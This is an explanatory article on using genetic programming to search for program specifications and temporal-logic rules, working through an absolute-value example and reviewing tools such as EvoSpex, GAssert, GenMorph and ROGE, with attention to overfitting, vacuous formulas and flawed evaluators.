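# Using genetic programming to search for specifications, and what the search overfits to

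## What is a specification, and how does genetic programming search for one?

Genetic programming (GP) is an automatic search method that evolves a population of computer programs or formulas. A computer generates a few hundred random candidates, then repeatedly gives each one a numerical score and makes new candidates by recombining and altering the high scorers, until one scores well enough or time runs out. A few researchers evolved small programs in the 1980s, and John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the idea as a field.

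A specification is a checkable statement of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Programmers need specifications to test code thoroughly or to prove it correct, but they seldom write them, as Molina, Ponzio and colleagues (2021) note in *EvoSpex*. So researchers have used genetic programming (GP) to search for them: contracts for code, rules for signals that change over time, and reward functions, which stand in for a specification when a machine learns by trial and error. GP returns the candidate with the highest score, which may not be the specification people wanted, even in an example small enough to check by hand.

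### A small program and its specifications

The program below computes the average size of the numbers in a list, ignoring their signs.

```
function abs(x):
    if x < 0: return -x
    return x

function mean_abs(list):
    total = 0
    for x in list:
        total = total + abs(x)
    return total / length(list)
```

*Getting Started with Dafny* (Koenig and Leino) teaches specification through preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and all three apply to this program. A precondition must hold before a function runs. `mean_abs` needs a non-empty list, because otherwise its last line divides by zero. A postcondition must hold when a function returns, as when the result of `abs` is at least 0. An invariant must hold every time execution reaches a given point. Here, `total` is at least 0 at the start of each pass through the loop, because it starts at 0 and each pass adds a result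 of `abs`, which the postcondition guarantees is non-negative.

Molina and colleagues take their definition of correctness from Tony Hoare's early work on program proofs. A program is correct if every terminating run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition ends in a state satisfying the postcondition.

By that definition, `abs` is correct with respect to "result at least 0", but so are many functions that don't compute the absolute value. The online guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, gives the example of a function that always returns 0. The guide fixes this with a stronger postcondition, meaning one that permits fewer behaviours. It requires the result to be at least 0 and to equal x or −x, which only the absolute value satisfies.

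A specification raises a false alarm when it rejects correct behaviour, and it misses a fault when it accepts incorrect behaviour. Papers on assertions, which are checks that programmers write into code, call these errors false positives and false negatives respectively. Molina and colleagues observe that programmers rarely count a missed fault as a defect in the assertion, whereas a false alarm means that the assertion is wrong. This makes some sense, since the loop invariant needed only the weak postcondition "result at least 0".

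### Scoring a specification

To find the postcondition of `abs` automatically, a computer needs a way to rank candidates. It can test each candidate on three valid pairs of input and output, (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (3, 3), and three invalid ones, (−2, −2), (0, 1) and (3, 4). A candidate earns a point for each valid pair it accepts and each invalid pair it rejects. Its total, at most 6, is its fitness. The six pairs are the training cases, and together with the code that counts the points they make up the evaluator. "Result at least 0" has a fitness of 4 because it accepts the three valid pairs and rejects (−2, −2), but wrongly accepts (0, 1) and (3, 4).

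Somebody had to make up half of that evidence, a step ordinary GP doesn't need. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) evolves a program for x² + x + 1 by running each candidate at 21 points between −1 and 1 and adding up its errors. The candidate x + 1 has a total error of 7.7, and the constant 2 has 17.98. Correct answers are enough here because a program gives one output per input, so the right answer at a point rules out every other answer there. A specification instead sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and the pair (3, 3) shows only that (3, 3) is acceptable, not whether (3, 4) is.

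Without the invalid pairs, the formula "result equals result" gets a perfect score. It is a vacuous specification, meaning one that is true of nearly every behaviour and so rules out almost nothing. This one is true of all behaviour. A tie-break in favour of short formulas would then rank it above the correct postcondition. The same problem arises beyond `abs`. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning formulas about how a system behaves over time, calls learning from positive examples alone an ill-posed problem, because the smallest formula consistent with them is "true".

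The survey describes one solution, which is to search for a strongest formula within a size limit. Such a formula fits the examples and is not implied by any other formula of permitted size that fits them. This rules out the vacuous answer, but if the size limit is large enough, the strongest formula that fits a handful of examples is a list of those examples. The procedure also still uses made-up negative examples, which it generates during the search. *EvoSpex* generates its negative examples in advance, by altering records of correct runs.

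### Trees and grammars

GP usually stores a candidate as a tree. In `result >= 0` the comparison sits at the root, with `result` and `0` below it as leaves, which makes three nodes. The full postcondition, with each operation written in front of its arguments, is

```
and(>=(result, 0), or(==(result, x), ==(result, -(x))))
```

and has 12 nodes, counting the minus sign as one.

Koza's original form of GP lets any subtree end up beneath any node, so every operation has to accept and return the same type of value. That suits arithmetic. It suits specifications badly, because they mix numbers with truth values, and a candidate such as "(result ≥ 0) + x" is gibberish. Grammar-guided GP avoids the problem by letting a formal grammar fix which candidates the search can build. For `abs`, five lines will do:

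```
<spec>  ::= <test> | ( <spec> and <spec> ) | ( <spec> or <spec> )
<test>  ::= <term> <cmp> <term>
<cmp>   ::= == | >=
<term>  ::= result | x | -x | <const>
<const> ::= 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4
```

Each line gives the options that may replace the name on its left. To build a candidate, start from `<spec>` and keep replacing until no names in angle brackets remain. The grammar has eight terms and two comparisons, which give 128 different tests and about 16.8 million ways to join three tests.

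Whoever writes the grammar decides which formulas the search can find. If we remove `-x` from the fourth line, no remaining formula is right for every integer, but the formula "result is 2, 0 or 3" is still available and has a perfect fitness of 6. Removing 2 and 3 from the last line instead would rule out that formula, but only someone who already suspected the answer would know to do it. Poli and colleagues warn that all such constraints carry biases, and that there is no general guarantee they make the search easier.

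There are two main ways to evolve candidates under a grammar. Peter Whigham's method, from the 1990s, stores each candidate as a tree that records which option replaced which name. It exchanges parts only if they came from the same name, so a `<term>` can replace a `<term>` but never a `<cmp>`. Grammatical evolution, which Ryan, Collins and O'Neill introduced in 1998, stores a list of integers and chooses each option by dividing an integer by the number of options and taking the remainder. At `<spec>`, which has three options, the integer 7 leaves remainder 1, which selects the option with "and", counting from 0. The drawback is that changing one early integer can alter what all the later ones mean.

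*Initialisation and Grammar Design in Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Computation* (Dick and Whigham, 2022) compared grammatical evolution, Whigham's method and plain random sampling on a set of benchmark problems, with about 25,000 candidates for each. Grammatical evolution did roughly as well as random sampling on several of the problems. Whigham's method did better and was less sensitive to how the grammar was phrased, though Whigham is one of the paper's two authors.

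### The search loop

The run begins with a random population, and Poli and colleagues recommend at least 500 candidates. In the usual method they describe, half of the trees grow every branch to a set depth, while branches in the other half may stop early. The depth limit varies so that the population contains many sizes and shapes. With the grammar above, most candidates will be useless, such as `3 >= x`, but a few will contain parts worth keeping.

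The evaluator then computes the fitness of every candidate, and the computer selects parents for the next generation. In the most common scheme, tournament selection, it draws a few candidates at random and makes the fittest of them a parent. Because only the ranking within each draw matters, one outstanding candidate cannot fill the next generation with its children, and a mediocre candidate can become a parent if the others in its draw are worse.

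Crossover makes a child from two parents. It copies the first parent, cuts out a random subtree, and puts a copy of a random subtree from the second parent in its place. Suppose that the tournaments pick these two:

```
result >= 0 and result == x
result == x or result == -x
```

Both have a fitness of 5. The first raises a false alarm on (−2, 2), and the second misses the fault in (−2, −2). If crossover replaces `result == x` in the first parent with the whole of the second, the child is

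```
result >= 0 and (result == x or result == -x)
```

which is the correct postcondition, with a fitness of 6.

Mutation replaces a random part of a single parent with new random material. Traditionally, crossover produces 90% or more of the children and mutation about 1%, and unaltered copies of fit candidates fill any remaining places. Suppose mutation changes the plain `x` in the second parent to 3. The child is `result == 3 or result == -x`, and its fitness is also 6. It is an absurd description of the absolute value, because for x = 5 it rejects the correct answer, 5, and accepts −5.

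Evaluation, selection and variation repeat until a candidate reaches a target fitness or the run reaches its limit, typically between ten and fifty generations. The run then returns the best candidate found so far. In this example the natural target is 6. Both children reach it, so the run returns whichever one the random choices produce first.

### Perfect scores and wrong specifications

Testing such candidates on held-out cases, which are independent and not used to compute the fitness, can tell them apart. The valid pair (5, 5) and the invalid pair (3, 2) are enough here.

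| Candidate | Nodes | Fitness | Accepts (5, 5), as it should | Rejects (3, 2), as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `result == result` | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| `result >= 0` | 3 | 4 | yes | no |
| `result == 3 or result == -x` | 8 | 6 | no | yes |
| `result == 2 or result == 0 or result == 3` | 11 | 6 | no | no |
| `result >= 0 and (result == x or result == -x)` | 12 | 6 | yes | yes |

Overfitting means scoring well on the training cases through features that do not hold on held-out cases. The 11-node formula overfits because it ignores x and only lists the three outputs that happened to occur. At x = 5 it raises a false alarm, and at (3, 2) it misses a fault because 2 is on the list. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) recommends splitting the data into three parts, one to compute fitness, one to reject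 overfitted candidates, and one to estimate how the remaining candidate will do on new data.

A popular alternative is to prefer short formulas, on the theory that a general rule is shorter than a list of instances. GP systems often do this by subtracting a penalty of c times the number of nodes from the fitness, where c is a constant. With c = 0.1, the correct postcondition drops to 4.8, the memorising formula to 4.9, and the half-memorised one, which has 8 nodes, to 5.2. With c = 0.5, the winner is `result == -x`, which has 4 nodes and a raw fitness of 5 and so scores 3, even though it rejects the valid pair (3, 3). No positive value of c makes the correct postcondition win, because the 8-node formula has the same raw fitness and every formula in this grammar that is right for all integers has at least 12 nodes. The theory is sound enough, but it needs more data than six pairs. Each further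 valid pair with a new output adds four nodes to a formula that lists outputs, while the general rule stays the same length.

The same penalty is also a standard way to limit bloat, which Poli and colleagues define as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". For example, appending a second `and result >= 0` to the correct postcondition increases it to 16 nodes without changing its verdict on any pair of integers. Bloat can be substantial in real runs. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) removed the ineffective code from evolved trees and found much smaller trees inside. Researchers have several competing theories of why this code accumulates. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite evidence that bloat and overfitting are independent, and the `abs` example shows how they can be, since the 16-node formula is bloated but correct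 on every input and the 11-node formula is wrong despite having no redundant code.

In all of these cases the evaluator's labels were correct and there were merely too few of them. Now suppose that a tool makes its invalid pairs by changing one of the two numbers at random. Changing the input in (3, 3) to −3 gives (−3, 3), which is perfectly correct behaviour under an "invalid" label. Put that pair in place of (3, 4). The correct postcondition now has a fitness of 5, and the following formula has 6:

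```
result >= 0 and (result == x or result == 2)
```

The candidate earns the extra point by rejecting a right answer. This is evaluator exploitation, which means raising the fitness through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. It needs a different remedy from overfitting. More training cases from the same tool would bring more wrong labels, and held-out cases from that tool could reward the same mistake, so someone has to find the flaw and repair it, or at least allow for it. Molina and colleagues call their altered examples "allegedly" invalid. Their fitness function ranks any candidate that rejects a recorded correct run below every candidate that accepts all such runs, however many of the alleged faults the first catches.

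## How does evolution infer assertions and contracts for program code?

Researchers could infer assertions automatically long before anyone used evolution to do it. Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced Daikon in 1999, and new tools are still usually compared with it. Daikon runs a program on a set of tests and records the values of variables at chosen points, such as when a function returns. It then fills in a fixed set of templates, such as "a ≥ b", with those variables and reports every property that no run falsified.

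For the three correct runs of `abs` used earlier, (−2, 2), (0, 0) and (3, 3), this rule would keep `result >= 0` and `result >= x`. If it had a template for upper bounds, it would also keep `result <= 3`, because no run contradicts it. The surviving properties, joined by "and", form the strongest formula that the templates can express and that holds for every run. Daikon therefore avoids vacuous answers without any invalid examples, but it needs many varied runs to avoid false alarms.

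In *Comprehending Object State via Dynamic Class Invariant Learning*, Boockmann and Lüttgen (2024) ran Daikon on Java's `BitSet`, which packs bits into an array of integers. Their recorded runs were not varied enough, so Daikon kept the property that these integers are never negative. Its invariant rejected 2,036 of 2,047 valid objects.

Missing templates cause the opposite error. Molina and colleagues tried Daikon on a Java method called `add`, which inserts a value into a list stored as a balanced tree. They gave it every valid list of up to four elements and removed the false assertions by hand. The remaining assertions compared old and new heights and sizes, and none mentioned the inserted value.

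### How EvoSpex collects evidence

Molina and colleagues built EvoSpex to find richer postconditions for Java methods. Its formulas can refer to every node reachable by following links. For `add`, EvoSpex returned a postcondition requiring that the inserted value be somewhere in the tree, that the recorded size match the number of nodes, and that no node be its own descendant. This describes insertion much better, but it leaves out where the value goes, so a faulty `add` that put values in the wrong position could satisfy it.

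EvoSpex gets its valid examples by bounded-exhaustive testing, which tries every case up to some size limit. The user names the methods that can build an object, such as a constructor and an insertion routine. EvoSpex tries all sequences of calls to these methods up to a fixed length, with numbers from a small range such as 0 to 2, and drops any sequence that leads to an object it already has. It then runs the target method on each object and stores the states before and after as a valid pair.

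To make an invalid pair, EvoSpex keeps the "before" state and overwrites one random field of the "after" state, or the return value, with a random value from the same range. If the new pair matches a recorded run, EvoSpex discards it. Otherwise it treats the pair as invalid, even though the method might produce that pair in an unrecorded run.

A method that always gives the same outcome from the same start can't do that, but some methods involve chance or depend on state outside the record. An altered pair can also be harmless even when the code never produces it, for example if the altered field is an unused slot at the end of an array.

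### Candidates and fitness in EvoSpex

EvoSpex uses a simpler representation than the trees of ordinary GP. Each candidate is a list of assertions joined by "and". In genetic algorithm terms, the list is a chromosome and each assertion is a gene. Every candidate in the first generation is a single assertion. EvoSpex creates some of these by evaluating an expression on a recorded pair and asserting that the expression equals the result, as in `this.size == 2`, so the initial population already contains memorised values.

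Crossover joins two candidates into one longer list, and EvoSpex applies it only to parents that accept every valid pair. The child also accepts every valid pair and rejects any invalid pair that either parent rejects, so it makes no more errors on the training cases than either parent. Mutation changes individual assertions, for instance by replacing `==` with `>=` or extending `this.root` to `this.root.left`.

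The fitness formula has two cases:

```
if P = 0:   fitness = MAX − N      + 1/(l + c) + m/l
if P > 0:   fitness = MAX − P − I  + 1/(l + c) + m/l
```

P is the number of valid pairs that the candidate wrongly rejects, N is the number of invalid pairs that it wrongly accepts, and I is the total number of invalid pairs. MAX is a constant. The fractions reward candidates that are short, simple, and have more assertions about the method's arguments, its result, or the change from before the call to after it. Here l is the number of assertions, c is their total complexity, and m is the number of assertions about the method.

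With 100 valid and 200 invalid pairs, and ignoring the fractions, an always-true formula scores MAX − 200 because it rejects no valid pair and accepts all 200 invalid ones. A formula that rejects all 200 invalid pairs but also one valid pair falls under the second case and scores MAX − 1 − 200, or MAX − 201. The useless formula scores higher, as Molina and colleagues intended, because the "invalid" labels are less reliable.

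They describe the ordering as guaranteed, but the fractions allow a small exception. Suppose the always-true formula is "every node equals itself", with l = 1, c = 3 and m = 0. Its fractions add up to 0.25, for a total of MAX − 199.75. Suppose the other formula is `result == 3`, with l = 1, c = 1 and m = 1. Its fractions add up to 1.5, for a total of MAX − 199.5, so the formula that rejects a correct run scores higher.

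This can only happen when the gap is exactly 1. Together, the two fractions shift the comparison by less than 2, so the intended order holds once the first formula catches at least one invalid pair or the second rejects at least two valid ones. The flaw probably does little harm, since it only affects formulas that catch no invalid pairs.

The evaluator exploitation seen with `abs` is a bigger worry, because a candidate that accepts every valid pair still gains a point for rejecting a mislabelled one.

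### EvoSpex and Daikon on 200 methods

Molina and colleagues measured their results with OASIs (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018), a checker for Java assertions that looks for both kinds of error. To find a false alarm, OASIs replaces the assertion with a branch that runs only when the assertion is false, then has a test generator search for an input that reaches the branch. For a subtraction function with the assertion `result != x`, the generator found 1057 − 0, where the result equals `x`.

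To find a fault that an assertion misses, OASIs creates a mutant, which is a copy of the program with a small artificial fault. It then searches for an input on which the mutant changes some variable but the assertion still passes. In one example, a function returns the larger of a and b, with the assertion `max >= a && max >= b`. A mutant returns −a in place of a. For the inputs −1 and −110 it returns 1, which is at least as large as both, so the assertion misses the fault. Adding the condition that `max` equals a or b lets the assertion catch it.

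The test covered 200 methods from 16 open-source Java projects. EvoSpex and Daikon worked from the same recorded runs.

| | EvoSpex | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions produced | 522 | 2,219 |
| Assertions that raise false alarms | 35 (6.70%) | 388 (17.49%) |
| Methods with at least one missed fault | 98 | 99 |

A programmer reading the output would have had to remove 388 false assertions from Daikon and 35 from EvoSpex. In the last row, however, OASIs found missed faults in practically the same number of methods for both tools, even though EvoSpex trained on invalid pairs, which should have made its assertions stronger. This measure is crude because a method with one missed fault counts the same as a method with fifty. Molina and colleagues wanted to count individual faults, but a problem in OASIs prevented it. They argue that EvoSpex's assertions are stronger, based on reading them.

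A second experiment compared EvoSpex's output with existing contracts for 23 methods in nine classes. For 17 of the methods, EvoSpex reproduced at least one of the contract's properties. The properties it missed often specified what a method must leave unchanged, such as the other keys in a table when a program adds an entry.

The search also produced false assertions for two of the nine classes, 4 out of 30 for one and 5 out of 33 for the other. All nine false assertions were true for every object within the size limit and false for some larger ones, so testing every object within the limit could not expose them. These two classes had the most fields, which presumably gave the search more numbers to compare and so more coincidences to find.

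Molina and colleagues' 2023 paper on the finished tool may contain another such assertion. Its main example is again a method that inserts a value into a tree-based list. One of the four inferred assertions requires the insertion position to be among the heights of the nodes along the tree's left edge, and a comment beside it describes this as the index being a valid position. Positions and heights are similar numbers in a very small tree. But a balanced tree with a hundred elements has fewer than ten levels, so a correct insertion at position 50 would violate the assertion.

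### GAssert: two populations and a checker in the loop

EvoSpex generates all its training cases before the search begins. *Evolutionary Improvement of Assertion Oracles* (Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2020) presents GAssert, which adds new cases during the search. GAssert takes an existing assertion, from a programmer or Daikon, and uses tree-based GP to look for a better one.

GAssert evolves two populations of 1,000 assertions in parallel. The first ranks assertions by false alarms, breaking ties by missed faults and then by size. The second ranks them by missed faults, then by false alarms. Alone, each population could converge on a useless assertion, since an always-true assertion raises no false alarms and an always-false one misses no faults. The populations therefore exchange their best members every 100 generations, which gives each one assertions that do well on the other's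 main criterion. GAssert returns the assertion with no false alarms and the fewest missed faults on the training cases.

Terragni and colleagues illustrate the loop with a function that returns the smaller of x and y, starting from the assertion `min < x`. OASIs finds that this assertion rejects the correct run min(3, 5) = 3 and accepts a mutant that returns 8 for the inputs 9 and 7. GAssert adds both cases to its training data and evolves `min <= x AND min <= y`. OASIs then finds a mutant that returns 0 for 3 and 7, which the new assertion accepts. In the next round, GAssert adds the condition that `min` equals x or y. OASIs finds no more errors in the assertion, and the loop stops.

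The trial started from Daikon's output for 34 Java methods. Terragni and colleagues used one pair of tools to generate tests and mutants for the search and a different pair for the held-out cases, so that the final evaluation was separate from training. The median result for every method had no false alarms on the held-out tests. The assertions also became stronger, with the held-out mutation score (the share of mutants that an assertion detects) increasing by an average of 34%.

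GAssert raised the mean score from 38% to 58%, but by the paper's count only 16 of the 34 methods improved. For about half of those 16, Daikon had found no assertion, so GAssert started from "true" and could hardly do worse.

The score on held-out mutants fell for a few methods. For one method of a stack class, missed training faults dropped from 10 to 0 while the held-out score fell from 60% to 50%. For a method in one of Google's libraries, missed training faults dropped from 55 to 0 while the held-out score fell from 74% to 68%. These drops look like overfitting to the training mutants, although each is a difference of only one held-out mutant.

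In a third, clearer case, GAssert shortened the assertion for another stack method from nine nodes to five. The training score did not change, but the held-out score fell from 88% to 50%, or from seven of eight mutants to four. The tie-break in favour of short assertions probably caused the drop by discarding a condition that was not needed to detect any training mutant.

Terragni and colleagues also ran a version of GAssert that chose parents at random and used fitness only to pick the best assertion it had found. This made it a stronger baseline than a fully random search. GAssert's assertions were better than this version's for 20 of the 34 methods on the training cases, but for only 17 on the held-out ones. The random version's were better for 6 and 10 methods respectively, usually by a small margin. Some of the advantage of guided search therefore did not carry over to new cases.

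### GenMorph: relations between runs

People who don't know a program's correct output may still know how two of its outputs should relate. For example, few people know the sine of 1.3 offhand, but sin(1.3) must be the negative of sin(−1.3). Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It has an input part (one input is the negative of the other) and an output part (one output is the negative of the other).

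*GenMorph* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) searches for these relations with the same two-population method as GAssert. It evolves only the output part of each relation and takes the input part from a short list of templates, such as adding a constant to an argument, swapping two arguments or reversing a list.

Their running example is `pow(k, e)`, which raises k to the power e. If the second run lowers e by 1, the correct relation is

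```
pow(k, e − 1) = pow(k, e) / k
```

Suppose the only evidence is one pair of runs, pow(−128, 2) = 16384 and pow(−128, 1) = −128, together with a mutant that returns −128 both times. The correct relation accepts the real pair and rejects the mutant. But so does this one:

```
pow(k, e − 1) ≠ pow(k, e)
```

The relation is false when k is 1, since every power of 1 is the same, and when k is 0. It also misses faults. The same mutant returns 2 for pow(2, 8) and 8 for pow(2, 7). Both results are wrong, but the relation accepts them because they differ.

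GenMorph tests its finished relations on new inputs and discards any that raise a false alarm. This filter removed more than half of the relations for 13 of the 23 methods in the trial, and left only 3% for a base-10 logarithm. All of these relations had held on every recorded correct run, so without the new inputs, most of the output for those 13 methods would have been wrong.

Ayerdi and colleagues count GenMorph as effective for 18 of the 23 methods, although their threshold was an average mutation score of just 20%. The average score exceeded 50% for ten methods. For 14 methods, the surviving relations also caught mutants that EvoSuite, a standard test generator, had missed.

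AutoMR, a rival tool, considers only false alarms during its search. GenMorph had a higher mutation score on nine of the ten numerical methods where Ayerdi and colleagues could compare the two. This result fits the idea that examples of incorrect behaviour lead to stronger specifications, but AutoMR can express only polynomial relations, which may also explain the difference.

### How good are artificial faults as evidence?

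All three evolutionary tools depend on artificial examples of incorrect behaviour, but they create these examples differently. EvoSpex alters a state directly, while GAssert and GenMorph alter the program and record what it does. An altered program is closer to a real bug, because code produced the bad state. However, many changes to a program don't affect its behaviour. Researchers call the resulting programs equivalent mutants, and failing to detect one is not a flaw in a specification.

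Many of the mutants that specifications fail to catch are equivalent to the original program. *MutDafny* (2025) reports on 284 mutants that Dafny specifications failed to catch. Of these, 157 were equivalent, 77 pointed to a real weakness, and 50 were unclear.

GAssert and GenMorph largely keep this problem out of their training data by dropping any faulty run whose recorded values match those of the original program. The problem could still affect the held-out mutation scores. If some of the held-out mutants were equivalent to the original program, even a perfect assertion would score below 100%, and GAssert's 58% would understate its performance.

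Boockmann and Lüttgen criticise tools such as EvoSpex for labelling altered states as invalid without checking them. Their own tool, Geminus, learns class invariants, which are conditions that every object of a class must satisfy between calls, without using evolution. It labels an altered object invalid only if the object makes a method crash unexpectedly or fail a test of general behaviour. In their experiments, its invariants never rejected a valid object, even for `BitSet`, where Daikon's rejected nearly all of them. But Geminus's invariants accepted 18,434 of 40,961 invalid `BitSet` objects, while Daikon's accepted only 55. Many of the invalid objects that Geminus's invariants accepted may have been harmless, with leftover values in parts of the array that the class never reads.

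### What the code does and what it should do

So far, "correct behaviour" has meant whatever the program did when the tool ran it. Suppose the programmer had left out the minus sign in `abs`, so that it always returned x. The recorded runs would be (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (3, 3), and the postcondition `result == x` would fit all of them. A tool that changed the first result to 2 to create an invalid example would label the correct answer invalid. Held-out tests would not reveal the mistake, because the same faulty program supplies their answers.

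Molina and colleagues call EvoSpex's postconditions regression oracles, meaning checks that warn a programmer when a later version of the program behaves differently from the current one. These checks are useful, but they can't show whether the current version is right. Terragni and colleagues say that a person has to confirm that GAssert's assertions match the intended behaviour, and Ayerdi and colleagues say much the same about GenMorph.

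People aren't very good at judging whether inferred invariants are correct. Jahangirova and colleagues cite a study in which developers judged invariants that a tool had inferred from running programs. On average, the developers accepted between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect invariants and rejected between 9.1% and 31.7% of the correct ones.

An inferred assertion can still lead someone to an existing bug. When OASIs reports a run that violates an assertion, either the assertion or the program may be wrong, and a person who knows what the code is for has to decide which. During their experiments, Jahangirova and colleagues found four real bugs in Apache Commons Math, a widely used Java library, and its developers fixed them.

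### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Tools newer than EvoSpex, GAssert and GenMorph tend to get their candidates from language models, but they keep much of the earlier tools' evaluators. *SpecMind* (2026) and *Spec-Harness* (2026) score a model's postconditions by whether they accept correct runs and how many faulty programs or outputs they reject. *Spec-Harness* points out that the postcondition "true" gets full marks on the first measure and zero on the second.

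*NOETHER* (2026) lists two alternatives to GenMorph for finding relations between runs. One extracts relations from tests programmers have written, so it can find only what those tests contain. The other asks a language model, and its results vary with the wording of the prompt.

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) introduces Oca, the most direct successor to Daikon. Oca uses a language model instead of fixed templates to propose invariants, then checks them against recorded runs. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, 18% of Oca's invariants were false in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. When used as properties for automatic testing, Oca's invariants exposed 9 of 25 real bugs and Daikon's exposed 4. Daikon's false-invariant rate was much lower in the EvoSpex trial (17.49%), which used different programs and gave Daikon every small case, so neither figure describes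 Daikon in general.

*SemLoc* (2026), a study of 809 faulty programs, also found that Daikon missed many faults. The researchers gave Daikon the tests that each program passed, and it produced an average of 78 invariants per program. In 451 of the programs, the failing tests violated none of them. Language models wrote only 3.4 constraints per program, and these ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of cases, against 3.8% for Daikon's invariants. According to the researchers, the language models did better because they were given the failing tests and described what the code should compute, whereas Daikon could only generalise from the passing runs.

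## How does it learn rules for signals that change over time?

An assertion describes a program at a single moment, such as when a function returns. Whether a ship's course or a patient's breathing is acceptable depends on the order and timing of events, so a rule for either has to refer to time. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds a few time operators to ordinary comparisons. GP can evolve STL formulas much as it evolves assertions, and STL provides a measure of how close a signal came to satisfying a formula, which helps the search.

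### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Suppose a car's speed, read once a second, is 42, 45, 48, 46 and 41 km/h. The rule that it must stay below 50 for these four seconds is

```
always[0,4] (speed < 50)
```

STL has two other main operators. "Eventually" requires a condition to hold at some time in the window. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment a second becomes true, as in "the speed stays below 50 until the car has left the village".

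STL also defines a number called robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For a comparison, robustness is the margin between the reading and the threshold. The five readings are below 50 by 8, 5, 2, 4 and 9, and "always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is 2. A positive number means that the signal satisfies the formula, and here every reading could shift by less than 2 without changing the result. For `eventually[0,4] (speed > 50)`, the margins are −8, −5, −2, −4 and −9. "Eventually" takes the largest, so the robustness is −2 and the signal violates the formula. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign.

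Robustness helps a search by separating near misses from candidates that are far off. The car violates both "always below 47" and "always below 20", but the first has a robustness of −1 and the second −28. Robustness is a bad score on its own, because "always below 1,000" has a robustness of 952 but is vacuous for any car.

### ROGE: evolve the structure, then tune the constants

*A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues, 2017) presents ROGE, an algorithm that takes signals experts have labelled good or bad and looks for a formula that separates them. ROGE uses evolution to search for the formula's structure and Bayesian optimisation to set its constants.

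1. ROGE creates a population of formulas with blanks for the constants, such as `eventually[a,b] (speed > k)`. Some have a single time operator, and the rest are random.
2. Bayesian optimisation fills in the blanks of each formula. It tries a few values, fits a statistical model to the resulting scores, and next tries values where the model predicts a high score or is very unsure.
3. ROGE takes the better half of the population as parents. It makes new formulas mostly by crossover, with mutation at most a tenth of the time.
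4. Bayesian optimisation fills in the new formulas. ROGE pools them with the old ones and keeps the better half.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of generations, and the formula with the highest score wins.

Nenzi and colleagues found that the search can go wrong if the first generation is entirely random, so the simple formulas in the first step matter.

They call the score the discrimination function:

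```
G = (mean robustness on good signals − mean robustness on bad signals)
    / (standard deviation on good signals + standard deviation on bad signals)
```

If robustness averages 3 for the good signals, with a standard deviation of 1, and −2 for the bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5, G is 5/2.5, or 2. A formula can't raise G by having a huge margin on everything, since that adds the same amount to both means. For example, "always below 50" and "always below 1,000" have the same G. ROGE therefore finishes by shifting all the thresholds in the formula by the same amount, so that robustness is positive on average for good signals and negative on average for bad ones.

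G doesn't measure the number of mistakes, though, and it can rank a formula above one that makes fewer. Here are two made-up formulas with their robustness on four good and four bad signals.

| | Good signals | Bad signals | Mistakes | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 1, 1, 1, 9 | −1, −1, −1, −9 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Formula B | 2, 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, −2, 1 | 2 | 0.96 |

Formula A classifies every signal correctly, but two of its margins are so large that they inflate the standard deviations. Shifting the thresholds in formula B cannot make it classify every signal correctly, because it gives one good signal a lower robustness than one bad signal.

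When ROGE selects parents and survivors, it also subtracts a size penalty from G. Nenzi and colleagues say this penalises large formulas, with a 50% penalty at size 5. But the preprint gives the penalty as g·p^size, where g is the average G in the current generation and p^5 = 0.5. That makes p about 0.87, so the penalty falls from 0.87g at size 1 to 0.5g at size 5 and 0.25g at size 10. Code that copied this formula would favour larger formulas, the opposite of what the text describes. The intended penalty may have been g·(1 − p^size), which also gives 50% at size 5 but grows with size. The printed version is probably a misprint, since ROGE's published formulas are short.

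### Ships and breaths

The first test used 2,000 simulated ship tracks, half normal and half anomalous, with 61 positions per track. Nenzi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth. This repeats until every part has been the test set. ROGE made no errors on the held-out tracks. A rival method that builds formulas from decision trees had an error rate of 0.01.

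One of ROGE's formulas was

```
(y > 22.46) until[49,287] (x <= 31.65)
```

where x and y are the ship's coordinates. All the ships start at the top right of the map. One kind of anomalous ship drops below the line y = 22.46 too early, and the other never gets as far left as x = 31.65. The decision trees needed nine "always" and "eventually" clauses for the same job, partly because their grammar had no "until". Since the held-out tracks came from the same simulated data, the perfect score shows that ROGE recovered the pattern in that data, which is a much easier thing than policing real ships.

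The second, harder test used 288 recorded breaths from a patient on a ventilator. In half of them, the patient tried to breathe in, but too weakly to trigger the machine. If this persists, it can cause permanent damage, so an early alarm would be valuable.

An earlier method, from a team that included two of ROGE's authors, counted a formula as false whenever a breath ended too soon to evaluate it. Ineffective breaths last longer than normal ones, so a formula about a late enough moment would be false for most normal breaths, whatever condition it placed on airflow. The team deliberately used length to tell the breaths apart. This works for sorting finished recordings but not for an alarm, because a breath's length isn't known until it ends.

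The evaluator gave the search information that the finished monitor would lack. Testing on held-out breaths would not have exposed this shortcut, because ineffective breaths really are longer. The rule would have kept working on new recordings, so it wouldn't count as overfitting.

Nenzi and colleagues removed it by cutting all the recordings to a common length of about two seconds. In six-fold cross-validation, ROGE had an error rate of 0.17, against 0.23 for decision trees. When they instead rescaled the full breaths to the same duration, the error rates fell to 0.05 and 0.07, respectively. That version has to wait for the breath to end, so 0.17 is the relevant error rate for an alarm.

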